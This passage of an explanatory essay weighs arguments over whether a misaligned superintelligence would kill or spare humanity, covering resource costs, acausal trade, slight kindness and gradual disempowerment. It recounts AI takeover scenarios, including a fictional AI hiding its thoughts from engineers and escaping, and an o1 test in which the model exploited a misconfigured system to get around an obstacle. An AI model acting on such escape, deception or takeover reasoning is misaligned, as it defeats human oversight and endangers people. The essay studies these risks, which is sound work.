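Soares's other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real competitor to the first. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. One commenter replied that even several AI guards per person would use a negligible share of such an AI's resources. But a completely indifferent AI would have no reason to use even that share to keep people alive, and the guarding would have to continue forever.

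An AI might destroy industrial society to stop people from building a rival superintelligence. This motive gives it much less reason to hunt down the people who are hardest to kill, because they are also the least able to build one. A few hundred survivors on a remote island, for example, would have no chip factory. The claim that they would die too depends on assuming that the AI wants their resources or ruins their habitat while doing something else.

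### Why plenty of room in space does not help

Soares argues that an AI could take resources from both space and Earth, so whether it takes Earth's would depend on whether they are worth more to it than the effort of collecting them. He is answering a common objection that Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, and that an AI could instead mine asteroids and collect sunlight in empty space, where cooling computers may also be easier.

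Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already put this into mathematics. They divide the universe into regions and let an agent act in each one. The agent's total score is the sum of its scores for the regions, and it is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the score. Let *V*₀ be the best score it can get elsewhere without using anything from the human region, and *V*₁ a higher score that it can reach with resources from there. Let Δ be the most that the state of the human region can matter to it. If gathering those resources pays for itself, every best plan takes something from the human region whenever

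*V*₁ > *V*₀ + Δ.

For an indifferent agent, Δ is zero, so any gain is enough. If the agent cares slightly, the earlier comparison between *w* and *c* − *b* applies again.

Their toy universe shows why abundance wouldn't protect humans from an indifferent AI. Each region is a row of binary digits. The agent can burn a digit to gain one unit of energy, or use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1, and its score is the number of 1s outside the human region. Suppose the human region has four digits and there are four 0s outside it. If the agent leaves the humans alone, it has to burn two of its own 0s to convert the other two, and scores 2. If it burns the humans' digits instead, it can convert all four of its 0s and score 4.

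If the agent has a million 0s outside the human region, it can score 500,000 without touching that region and 500,002 by burning it, so the agent still burns it. The extra space gives the agent more uses for energy without reducing what it gains by burning the human region.

The paper acknowledges that its model is simple. The agent never makes a mistake, stands outside the world it acts on, and always finds the best plan. A real system might overlook or ignore a gain of two parts in half a million. Still, the model shows that a large universe gives an indifferent AI no reason to spare Earth.

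Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares asking an AI to leave a gap in its Dyson sphere for Earth to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of $170 billion. Earth catches about the same proportion of the sun's light, one part in 2.2 billion. Arnault could easily afford the $77, but will not pay it unless he wants to. Yudkowsky adds that keeping every human body running takes only about 800 billion watts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. On this argument, human survival depends on whether the AI wants people alive, not on how big the solar system is.

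Trading their work for sunlight would protect people only while that work was worth more to the AI than whatever else it could do with the food, land and sunlight they live on. Economists since David Ricardo have known that a country can gain from trading with a neighbour that is worse at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each need thirty hot dogs and thirty buns, and trade cuts the better producer's work from 26 hours to 25 and the worse producer's from 50 to 45. But the example compares trade only with leaving each other alone, and the stronger country might gain even more by taking the weaker one's land.

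An AI might also take a few gigawatts and stop, as many people stop working once they have enough money. Yudkowsky replies that a company whose AI fled to the woods with one solar panel would consider that AI a failure and build another. Training on hard problems also rewards persistence. In a 2024 OpenAI test, the o1 model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text.

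In that episode, a model got around an obstacle to finish a limited task, which is poor evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources. Yudkowsky argues more abstractly that an AI with a hundred odd goals would always want more energy if even one of those goals could always be met a little better with a little more. An AI satisfied with modest results might also build a more ambitious one to do its work. These arguments are plausible for a system with large, open-ended aims, but they do not show that training has to produce such a system.

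### The 2025 versions and the technology they need

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes its argument through a story. In The Spectator's retelling, an AI called Sable hides its thoughts from its engineers, escapes, and recruits human helpers through cults and organised crime. It sets up a laboratory in a barn and eventually makes tiny factories that build machines as strong as diamond. Solar cells darken the sky, and crops fail. Fusion generators copy themselves every hour until the oceans boil and anyone still alive dies.

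*The Problem*, an essay MIRI posted online the same year, gives the reasons without the story. It repeats Soares's points about resources and rivals but emphasizes the side effects of industry more. If self-replicating machinery grew exponentially, its waste heat and pollution could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months, even if the AI was too powerful to see people as a threat. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

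A rough calculation shows how heat alone could leave no one alive. Suppose there is one generator that gives off one watt of heat, and the number of such generators doubles every hour. After 57 hours, they would together give off as much heat as Earth absorbs from sunlight. Doubling the planet's heat supply would warm the surface by very roughly 50°C, which would kill people on every continent.

Shortages of fuel and raw materials might stop such growth almost at once, and one commenter on Soares's post doubts that such machines are possible, arguing that intelligence cannot suspend the laws of thermodynamics. But an ordinary industry of robots, mines and power stations could produce as much heat. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, and about thirteen doublings would bring that to the same level. An industry that ran on nuclear fusion and doubled every year would get there in thirteen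 years. Doubts about tiny machines are therefore a better reason to expect a slower disaster than to expect people to survive it. An AI could avoid the heat by moving its industry into space, but an indifferent one would do so only if that took fewer resources.

Speed matters more to premise 5, that a superintelligence would be able to win. *The Problem* imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, doing about two centuries of thinking each week. It concedes that experiments take time, just as a car a hundred times faster would not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster. A reader commenting on the essay on the discussion site LessWrong objects that it still relies on very rapid progress. The reader argues that if people had three years to work with AIs of roughly human ability before anything much stronger arrived, they could learn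 from those systems and prepare. An earlier, weaker AI might also try to take over and fail, which would put everyone on guard.

Reviewers of the book found similar gaps. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, called the book's central thesis unproven and listed three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Collier complained in *More Was Possible* of "premises that aren't fully explained". These criticisms bear on whether an indifferent AI would ever win, not on the claim about what it would do afterward.

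### One AI or many

Throughout his post, Soares refers to "the AI", as if only one would matter. Several commenters thought this unlikely. Soares replied that a single AI might gain a decisive advantage quickly enough to keep any fight over resources short.

The argument also applies to a world with many AIs instead of a single ruler, if none of them cares about people. As another commenter noted, they could divide up the sun and the Earth among themselves and leave humans out of the negotiations. *On Eating the Sun* (2025), a LessWrong post, considers both AIs that coordinate and AIs that compete. Coordinated AIs would act much like one agent with long-term plans, and the post predicts that they would eventually use up the sun, though they might be careful about irreversible steps. If the AIs competed, each would want more machines than the others. Competition could be worse for people,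 because an AI that slowed down to keep the Earth livable might lose to one that did not.

Having many AIs weakens the argument in two ways. Tarsney points out that in a world of many powers, much like the present one, seeking more power is risky and no one can hope to get nearly all of it, so we can predict less about what an agent will do from the fact that power is generally useful. Having more AIs also makes it more likely that at least one will care about people. If ten AIs each had an independent 10% chance of caring slightly about people, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one did. But AIs trained in similar ways would probably turn out alike, and if only one cared, it would have to be strong enough to protect the Earth from the other nine or rich enough to pay them to leave it alone.

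### Why an AI might not care at all

So far the argument shows only what follows if an AI is completely indifferent to people. In reply to critics, Soares acknowledged that the post is "not enough to carry the argument that we'll likely all die from AI". That conclusion also requires premise 6, that an AI is unlikely to care about people at all.

MIRI's case for that premise starts with how companies make AI. Engineers do not write an AI's goals into it. They repeatedly adjust a huge network until its behaviour scores well, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Similarly, natural selection "trained" humans only to pass on their genes, but they ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. An AI might likewise acquire goals that fit its training but diverge from what its makers wanted once it could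 reshape the world. *The Problem* adds that nobody can safely test for this, because an AI that has no chance to take over may behave differently from one that does.

Small systems have already learned the wrong lesson in this way. Thorstad describes one that learned to put a bucket over its head after researchers rewarded it for leaving few dry tomatoes in view. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that such cases reveal much about superintelligence, because these systems were very simple and language models understand a good deal about morality. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

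MIRI responds that an AI can pass an ethics test without having human values. That is true, so an AI's answers in a chat are weak evidence of what it would do with real power. But this does not show that the values are missing. MIRI explains well how training could fail, but has much less evidence that it must fail completely.

The 2023 post argues that making an AI care even a tiny bit about humans, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its own goals, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". It therefore disputes the common expectation of a partial failure, in which an AI would care at least a little. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that human values have many parts, and that an AI with most of them is different from one that gives a little weight to all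 of them. An AI with every human value except a liking for novelty, for example, might repeat the same perfect day for ever.

An AI with a kind preference could still act on it in ways that turn out badly for humans. Suppose it devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people permanently to the values of the 2020s, or decide that worms count as people and build a paradise for them. Its other preferences would also interfere. Just as humans who love nature might remove its parasites if they could, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to edit them first.

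The website concedes that engineers would not have to list every human value. In principle, they could build an AI that pursues whatever people are trying to do and works out the details itself. But they would still need a reliable way to give the system any chosen goal. This difficulty supports the comparison with full alignment, because engineers who could deliberately make a superintelligence care about people a little, in the right way and permanently, could probably make it care a lot.

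That reasoning applies to care that somebody installs on purpose. Care could also arise by accident, since companies train AIs on human writing to work with humans. Yudkowsky answers that if Arnault gave $77 each to random projects until his money ran out, he would fund fewer than three billion of them, out of far more possible projects. But people would not be a random choice among the things an AI might care about. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that there are many plausible ways a mind could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it.

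The website's examples are also stronger evidence for misery than for extinction. People would still be alive if their values were frozen in the 2020s or if their every spiteful wish came true. The site describes a future in which people flourish as a narrow target. Survival alone is a wider target, and an AI could hit it while getting nearly everything else wrong.

The better reason for pessimism about survival itself is that an AI that likes humans might come to like something similar instead. If it valued conversation, gratitude or faces, it might at first keep people because they supplied these things, and later build something that supplied them better. Soares told Christiano it was moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans", but declined to count an optimised imitation of humanity as survival. Soares also allowed that people might get a small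 future on a spare asteroid or in a zoo kept by aliens, but had not thought much about the odds because humanity would still lose almost everything it could have had.

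## The case that a misaligned AI might still keep people alive

In a 2023 reply to Soares's post, Christiano said the crux was whether an AI would care about humanity even a tiny amount, and complained that the post did not address this question. He guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. If the gain is that small, even a tiny preference for keeping people alive or for killing them would decide whether they survive.

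### What sparing people would cost

On Christiano's account, the main drawback for an AI of keeping people alive is delay. Expanding its industry as fast as possible would make Earth unlivable, so sparing people would slow it down, by something closer to a month than a year. As Soares noted, delay puts some distant galaxies out of reach, but a year's delay loses an AI only about one part in several billion of what it could ever have reached. The energy in living things is negligible by comparison. Christiano also thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to guard people and face almost no risk of serious trouble from them.

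Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reached similar figures in 2025. An AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, delay the most damaging work until it had moved people into them, and then keep expanding its industry even if that boiled the oceans. Keeping the Earth livable would take longer, because more of the growth would have to happen in space. Scanning people's brains and running them as digital copies, or "uploads", would take fewer resources.

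The table gives Greenblatt's estimates. The last column applies the same fractions to everything humanity produces in a year, about $100 trillion.

| What the AI keeps | Delay | Share of its long-run resources | Same share of humanity's yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads only | The time it takes to scan everyone | About a trillionth, perhaps less | About $100 |
| Living people in shelters | Probably under a month | Well under a billionth | Well under $100,000 |
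| A livable Earth | Probably under a year | Probably under a billionth | Probably under $100,000 |

These are guesses about technology that nobody has built, but the disagreement with MIRI does not depend on them. Christiano pointed out that if industry grew as fast as MIRI expects, the delay from sparing people would be hours or days, an even smaller sacrifice for the AI.

The opening section's rule was that an AI spares people when *b* + *w* > *c*. Leave aside *b*, whatever use people are to the AI, and measure the other two as fractions of everything the AI could have. It then spares people if the weight it gives their survival is greater than the fraction of its resources that sparing them costs:

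*w* > *c*.

Suppose keeping people alive takes one billionth of an AI's resources, and the AI gives their survival a weight of one millionth. The weight is a thousand times the share of resources needed, so the AI would spare people even if the true share were 500 times larger. An AI with a weight of one ten-billionth would not use a billionth of its resources to keep people's bodies alive, but it would use a trillionth to store and run their minds. An AI with a weight of zero would do neither.

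Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on treating fictional characters well, and on honouring gods that most of the world doesn't believe in. A millionth would be $100 million a year, and Christiano thought people spend much more than that on protecting weaker creatures. But a commenter replied that people spend vastly more on meat, cheese and eggs than on animal welfare. An AI that cared a little about people could likewise harm them while pursuing something it cared about more.

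Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, which compares Earth's sunlight to $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune, is aimed at people who think the size of the solar system would protect humanity even if no AI cared about it. Christiano makes a different claim, so the essay does not directly answer him. A reader of the LessWrong version, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, accepted that superintelligences that don't care about people will not leave them sunlight. Greenblatt also expects everyone to die if the AIs in power have no motive to keep people alive and nobody gives them one.

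The size of the universe matters if an AI cares slightly about people. The more resources it has elsewhere, the smaller Earth's share of the total, and the less it needs to care about people to keep them alive. Size makes no difference if the AI cares a great deal, because it would keep people alive even if it had only one planet, or if it is indifferent, because it would not do so even if it had a billion galaxies.

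### Where slight care could come from

In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne group the ways humanity could survive into the far future under four stories, and argue that each faces its own challenges. In the first, a scientific barrier keeps AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. In the second, humanity bans the research that would make it so. In the third, extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In the fourth, people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy them. An obvious challenge for the third story is to explain why an AI that its makers failed to align would have such goals.

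An AI might acquire some kindness from its training. Companies build language models from human writing, which contains a good deal of kindness, and then reward them for being helpful and considerate. Christiano argued that humans are the only example so far of a highly intelligent mind, and that they evolved to be kind without anyone intending it. AI developers could likewise fail at everything they meant to do and still produce a system with a little kindness. If an AI has many separate preferences, as humans do, there are also more chances that at least one of them favours people.

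Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from an unusual set of accidents. Our ancestors traded favours but could not keep track of them exactly. They lived mostly among allies and used empathy to predict what others would do. They also acquired religions and moral beliefs, and evolution stopped shaping them soon after they became clever. A machine with a different history would have none of these reasons to be kind.

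Christiano answered that having many causes makes kindness look less like a fluke. If one rare accident had produced it, other minds would probably lack it, but if ten separate things each pushed humans toward it, a different mind would probably have some comparable pushes. AIs, for instance, learn in an environment that rewards kindness to humans. The only one of Yudkowsky's reasons that Christiano found compelling was that developers keep training AIs as they become more intelligent, so training could remove kindness if it lowered a system's reward. Christiano thought the chance of slight kindness might be about 50% or somewhat lower, but that an estimate near zero "seems like a joke".

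A 2024 LessWrong post revived the debate by collecting the old exchange and asking for better arguments. One reply attributed the dispute to different assumptions about how alignment fails. An AI that learns a distorted version of what its developers wanted may keep some concern for people, while one that learns an unrelated goal and only pretends to share theirs may have none. Another reply warned that it would not be safe to rely on an AI inheriting human kindness. St Francis preached to animals, but Spinoza dismissed their suffering, and people have repeatedly withdrawn kindness from other humans they saw as outsiders.

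Care might also take the form of respect for beings that already exist. An AI designing a universe from scratch probably wouldn't include humans, because the matter could serve almost any goal better in another form. But a person who wouldn't choose to create a rude neighbour can still object to killing one. Christiano defined kindness as caring about what weaker creatures actually want, rather than what an ideal version of them would be like. Greenblatt thought that if people met aliens who wanted to stay on their planet rather than make way for computers, many would leave them alone, even if they had to give something up, and that an AI might do the same.

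Critics called such respect for others' wishes a very narrow target. One asked readers to imagine aliens whose settled morality told them to build a machine that would turn them all, children included, into paperclips. Many humans would want to stop them, by force if necessary. The example shows that people override others' wishes when those wishes horrify them. It provides less evidence about ordinary cases, where the weaker party only wants to go on living.

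### Payment from a distance

Even an indifferent AI might keep people alive if somebody compensated it for doing so, because the compensation would add to *b*, what the AI gains from people. In weighing the reasons to expect an AI to have some motive to spare people, Greenblatt gave about 60% of the weight to compensation of this kind and about 40% to kindness.

In the most literal version, an AI might store scans of human brains in case it later met an alien civilisation that wanted to buy them. Soares thought this plausible but noted that most people would call being scanned and stored in this way "death".

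The stranger version is acausal trade, in which two parties who can never make contact each do what the other wants because they predict that the other will do the same in return. An AI might spare humanity, for example, because it predicts that a civilisation it cannot contact rewards AIs that do so.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, turned this into a concrete plan. If humanity succeeds in aligning AI and spreads across the universe, it could run many simulations of worlds like the present one, detailed enough to fool a young AI that has just taken over. If the AI prevents other dangerous AIs and permanently commits itself to leaving humans free on Earth for at least a billion years, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. The AI has to make this commitment before it becomes clever enough to find out whether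 its world is real. If it harms the humans or tries to find out first, it would get at most a computer to live on.

An AI that had just taken over the real world would then have to wonder whether it was in one of these simulations. Let *p* be the chance it gives to that. Sparing the humans gains it ten planets if it is being tested and costs it one planet, the Earth, if it is not. An AI that wants as many planets as possible spares people when

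10*p* > 1 − *p*,

or when *p* is above one in eleven. The simulators could lower that threshold by offering more. Anyone who believes that more resources always produce proportionately more good would regard this as a poor bargain, since it gives away several planets to save one. Matolcsi accepts that but would pay anyway to stop people's children from being killed.

Soares raised three objections. The first is that humanity may succeed in too few possible worlds. If success depended on 75 coin flips all coming up heads, it would happen in about one world in 38 billion trillion, and the winners could hardly give the losers a single star even if they gave up everything. Matolcsi thinks this is far too pessimistic and would estimate the odds from humanity's position two hundred years ago, when more outcomes were possible. The second objection is that the winners would have to guess what each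 AI wanted, whether paperclips or gold obelisks. The simulations avoid this problem because the AI gets planets to use largely as it likes. The third is that the winners might prefer to keep the planets for themselves. Matolcsi answers that a few willing donors would be enough.

The weakest step is *p*. Clever AIs might well suspect that they live in a simulation, but the plan works only if they see a substantial chance that theirs is run by friends of humanity who reward mercy. Other simulators might reward something else or nothing at all. The AIs must also act on such reasoning, and Greenblatt acknowledged that they might not.

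### Workers, bees and horses

An AI might also keep people alive because it needs them. Yudkowsky has described an attack in which everyone on Earth falls dead in the same second, and the research group AI Impacts argued that this would also doom an AI that still relied on human workers. AI chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes a chain of specialised firms around the world. Much of the necessary skill has never been written down, and engineers learn it by working beside other engineers.

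An AI might work out for itself how to do the work it needs people for, but it could not be sure it had succeeded until it tried. AI Impacts thinks people would find it easier to notice an AI practising chip manufacture than to notice it lying about its goals. One commenter replied that the argument overstates the difficulties because it doesn't consider how a clever AI would look for ways around each one. The commenter agreed that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the useful question was how long. An AI's dependence on people protects them from a sudden attack, but only until robots can do the work.

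In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) argues that people could have something to bargain with even after an AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Thompson imagines an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. The AI does better by stealing the zinc than by buying it, unless people punish theft. People will punish theft whenever losing the zinc would hurt them more than carrying out the punishment would, and an AI that foresees this will buy the zinc instead.

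Thompson then weakens humanity's position step by step:

- If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can flee to another AI. The first one steals less to stop them leaving.
- If there are no rivals, the AI resembles a king who expects a long reign. It takes some of what people produce and leaves enough for them to go on producing.
- If the AI has no lasting stake in humanity, people can still threaten to produce only what they need to live. Nobody can steal goods that do not exist yet, so the AI pays for them in advance.

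People are worse off at each step. Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish nor escape the AI and it considers only the short term.

A patient ruler can gain more by taking part of what people produce each year than by seizing everything at once. Suppose people produce 100 units a year. An AI can seize all 100 now, after which production stops, or take 20 every year. If it values each year's goods at 10% less than the previous year's, the 20 units a year are worth 200 to it in total, so it does better by letting people live.

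But the AI has a third choice, which is to remove the people and use their land and sunlight for machines that produce 1,000 units a year. Soares makes this point in *But why would the AI kill us?*, writing that an AI stops trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into "an even better trading partner". Thompson's argument therefore gives no reason to expect such an AI to keep people alive.

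*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) disputes the argument, often made by people who doubt that an AI would trade with humans, that humans do not trade with ants. Ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning pipes, chasing other insects out of fields and repairing cracks that human hands cannot reach. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day, and that for $5 they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria. Humans do not hire ants because they cannot tell them what the job is or what it pays.

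An AI would not have that problem with people. Even someone with no useful skills could get out of the way when asked, which may be easier for the AI than killing them. Grace concedes that the comparison is also discouraging in one way, because ants can do things humans cannot, while AIs may eventually do everything humans can.

Another writer tells a parable about bees. In 10,000 BC, the cleverest bees warn that humans are becoming powerful and might wipe them out. The danger is real, but the bees have overlooked pollination, which gives humans a reason to protect them. The writer adds that greater power makes it easier to avoid or help another species as well as to destroy it, so power alone doesn't make destruction more likely. This is reasonable as long as there is enough space and other resources for both species. The writer notes that humans mostly ignore plankton, but humans have also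 destroyed many rainforest species, without meaning them any harm, because they wanted the land. An AI that wanted all the sunlight would be competing with almost all life on Earth.

Soares replies by comparing people to cows and horses. Farmers keep cows because nobody can yet turn the same ingredients into something more useful, and cattle numbers may collapse once laboratories can grow good meat. Cars replaced working horses, and Yudkowsky adds that feeding a horse is not always profitable. The essay *What about the horses* also discusses the comparison. Its author had earlier argued that AI would not make human labour worthless, and some critics accepted this but thought people's work might still be worth less than the cost of keeping them alive.

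The horse comparison supports a partial catastrophe better than it supports extinction. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules at the peak and only about 3 million by 1960, yet horses are in no danger of dying out. Soares says the remaining horses are there because some people enjoy having them around. That slight care saved horses when trade did not, even though most people never think about them.

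People might try to bargain with an AI while it still needs them, letting it grow in return for its promise of a share of the universe. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this would fail. The AI would have no practical reason to keep its word once nobody could punish it, just as European colonists broke treaties with Native American tribes that had become too weak to resist. It might sincerely mean to keep the promise and change its mind later, much as adults do not feel bound by what they promised at the age of four. People also cannot look inside a young AI to see which promises it will keep as a superintelligence, so the AI gains nothing by being the kind that keeps them.

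### When slight care would not be enough

Soares worries that even a kind AI would replace people with something it liked better. Soares might pay $5 to satisfy every fish's wishes, but would rather spend the money turning the fish into creatures that could learn the meaning of friendship. An AI might likewise choose to transform people rather than satisfy their wishes.

Christiano thought this misdescribed ordinary kindness. When people try to help somebody who hates the help, they usually stop and try something else, and they do not need a complete theory of the person's values to see that the person would rather not be killed. Another participant asked why an AI that was unsure what people wanted would not leave them alone. Soares partly conceded, moving somewhat towards the view that an AI would keep existing humans and warp them, but said only that the argument might support a chance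 of at least 1 in 1,000.

A reader in the 2024 discussion offered a better defence of Soares's worry, arguing that people learned to care for one another well because those being cared for could complain and, over many generations, forced their carers to improve. Nobody could force a ruling AI to listen, so its care might stay as clumsy as the care people show to animals.

The meaning of "slight" causes a second difficulty. A reader commenting on Greenblatt's estimates argued that an AI that cares slightly about people need not give them even a slight share of the universe. The reader gave the example of someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. That person does not spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples but, given the choice, buys only peaches. If an AI could reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be one galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. An AI that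 valued every galaxy equally would spare people only if it valued them more than a galaxy. The weight of one millionth in the earlier example would mean valuing humanity as much as a thousand galaxies, which does not seem slight.

Greenblatt answered that people do not usually think this way. Even someone who believes in maximising the total good would probably refuse to kill everyone on Earth in return for another galaxy. By slight care, Greenblatt meant a willingness to give up a tiny fraction of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. Greenblatt agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would lack this willingness. Whether people are safer because sparing them needs few resources therefore depends on how an AI's values are structured as well as what they favour. It protects people from an AI with many aims, or with some reluctance to harm, but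 does little against one that tries to maximise the total of a single quantity across the universe.

If a small motive can decide what happens to Earth, it could be a motive other than kindness. The same reader suggested that an AI might want to make the planet more beautiful, more law-abiding or better for wildlife, and remove the people in the process. Greenblatt replied that the AI could do almost anything it liked with the Earth and still keep people alive somewhere else using very few extra resources. That argument depends on the AI having at least some wish to keep people alive. If it slightly disliked them, it would have no reason to spare them, even if doing so took few resources.

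An impatient AI could lose far more by sparing people. The estimate of a billionth assumes an AI that values a galaxy as much in ten billion years as it does today. If it instead valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about 0.08% of everything it hopes to gain. That is more than 800 times what an AI would give up if it put a weight of one millionth on people's survival. That weight would justify a month's delay only if the AI discounted the future by less than about 0.0012% a year. An impatient AI might still spare people if it cared about them much more, or if it found a way to shelter them without slowing down.

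Slight care would also do little to protect people while an AI was still fighting for control. If killing them raised its chance of winning by one percentage point, its expected gain would be 1% of everything it hoped to have. That is ten thousand times the weight it would give to their survival if that weight were one millionth. A very powerful AI would have less need to kill anyone, because it could expect to win anyway. Christiano therefore thought a weaker AI was more likely to kill large numbers of people to take power.

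Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If every AI pauses its growth for a month, each loses almost nothing, but one that pauses alone can fall disastrously behind. If two rivals each double their industry every year, the one that pauses for a month ends up about 6% smaller than the other. If they double every month, it ends up half the size. If they double every hour, as the machines do in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, pausing for a day leaves it nearly 17 million times smaller. Very fast growth therefore reduces what an AI with no rivals gives up by sparing people, but greatly increases what an AI in a race gives up.

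Competition might also change what AIs value. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* recounts an older worry of the essayist Scott Alexander's. AIs can copy themselves very quickly, so they might compete until each had barely enough to survive, and any value that did not help them spread would disappear. A small concern for humans could well be one of those values. A patient AI could preserve that concern by acting exactly like its ruthless rivals until the competition ended and only then acting on it, but by that time humans might all be dead.

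AIs could avoid the race if they could trust one another. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* describes FairBot, a program MIRI's researchers designed for a game in which each player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates. FairBot reads the other player's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code is quite different. Superintelligences that could inspect one another in this way might all agree to slow down for a month, and they would lose so little that one AI with a slight concern for people might be able to offer the others enough to accept. They would have to agree before their industries made the Earth unlivable.

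## Survival without control as a catastrophe

An AI that used a billionth of its resources to keep people alive would still decide what happened to everything else. Many people who worry about AI consider that outcome nearly as bad as extinction. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort expert opinion into schools and call one the "extinction doctrine", even though some of its members predict that humans will survive in permanent subjugation. They keep the name partly because they consider such outcomes similar to extinction in scale and just as hard to reverse.

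### Carlsmith's last premise

Carlsmith argues from six premises. The first five together imply that AIs will permanently disempower nearly all humans by 2070, and the sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives the sixth a 95% probability if the first five are true.

The premise depends on which futures civilisation could realistically reach. Carlsmith argues that a future can be "open", in the sense that AIs in power could choose it, and still be extremely unlikely, just as a person standing at a window is free to jump out but won't. He is responding to the objection that a wonderful future would still be possible under AI rule, because the AIs could create one or hand power back. Their ability to do so makes little difference if they have other goals.

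The premise covers only disempowerment that people did not intend. Carlsmith does not claim that humans have a deep right to rule over AIs, and he thinks some AIs might one day have fair claims to political rights. Sharing power with conscious, cooperative AIs might even be the right path if people chose it knowingly, but a takeover would decide the question before they understood it.

Carlsmith adds that human disempowerment would be much less bad for the future if the AIs would create a good future themselves. This could happen if they were conscious and happy, if their goals partly matched human ones, or if they converged on good goals as they came to understand more. Carlsmith doubts that moral truth would cause such convergence, since an AI built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent. Intelligent minds might instead converge because cooperation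 benefits them. That possibility is harder to assess, but clever humans have committed many atrocities, and AIs much more powerful than people would have little need to cooperate with them.

Some people go further and would welcome replacement by AI. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. If minds matter because of what they can experience and achieve, it is hard to see why only biological ones should count.

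That is a reason to think some possible successors would be worth having, but the AIs that happened to win power might not be among them. Carlsmith writes that people have "very little idea" how to tell which artificial systems deserve moral concern, so humanity could give way to machines that experience nothing. The comparison with descendants is also weak where it matters most to people now alive, because parents usually have some say in how their children grow up, and children do not normally take their parents' home and freedom by force. A slow handover that people had agreed to would avoid both problems.

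### A takeover that leaves people alive

An AI could take power without killing many people. Carlsmith thinks it might rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services and using the money to gain influence. Its developers might also have succeeded in training it not to harm humans directly but failed to stop it from seeking power in other ways. Such an AI might prevent anyone from overruling it without ever attacking anyone.

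People could lose control of their future without any single AI ruling the world. Carlsmith points out that no one human or institution rules the world today, but chimpanzees still have no say in what happens to their forests. People would be in a similar position if AIs with unwanted goals ran most of the economy and did most of the research, even if those AIs competed with one another.

People and AIs might also reach a compromise. An AI could have so many backup copies that removing it would mean shutting down the internet, or it could control weapons that made fighting it too destructive. People might then let it keep some of its power in return for keeping some of theirs. Carlsmith doubts this would last, because AIs with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power and would keep getting chances to take it.

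Life after a takeover might be poor or comfortable. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if one really expected people to be confined to the solar system and "shackled forever to a low tech level", but he thought that outcome unlikely. A commenter replied that an AI could easily avoid both restrictions and give people a small share of its resources. A small share of a galaxy could provide better medicine, housing and food than anyone has today. A takeover could therefore improve the lives of everyone now alive while depriving humanity of almost all its potential.

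### Losing influence slowly

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it, even if each system does what its owner asks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that steady improvements in AI could eventually disempower humanity even if AIs never coordinate to seek power.

According to this argument, institutions serve people now partly because voters and customers can demand things, and partly because institutions cannot work without people. The second reason disappears once machines do the same work better and more cheaply.

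Companies pay wages because they need workers, and workers spend the money on food, houses and films, so companies produce those things. If AIs do the work and make most of the decisions, wages stop, and companies produce whatever the remaining buyers want. A company that keeps its human managers may lose business to a faster rival that has replaced them, so even owners who dislike the change would feel pressure to go along with it.

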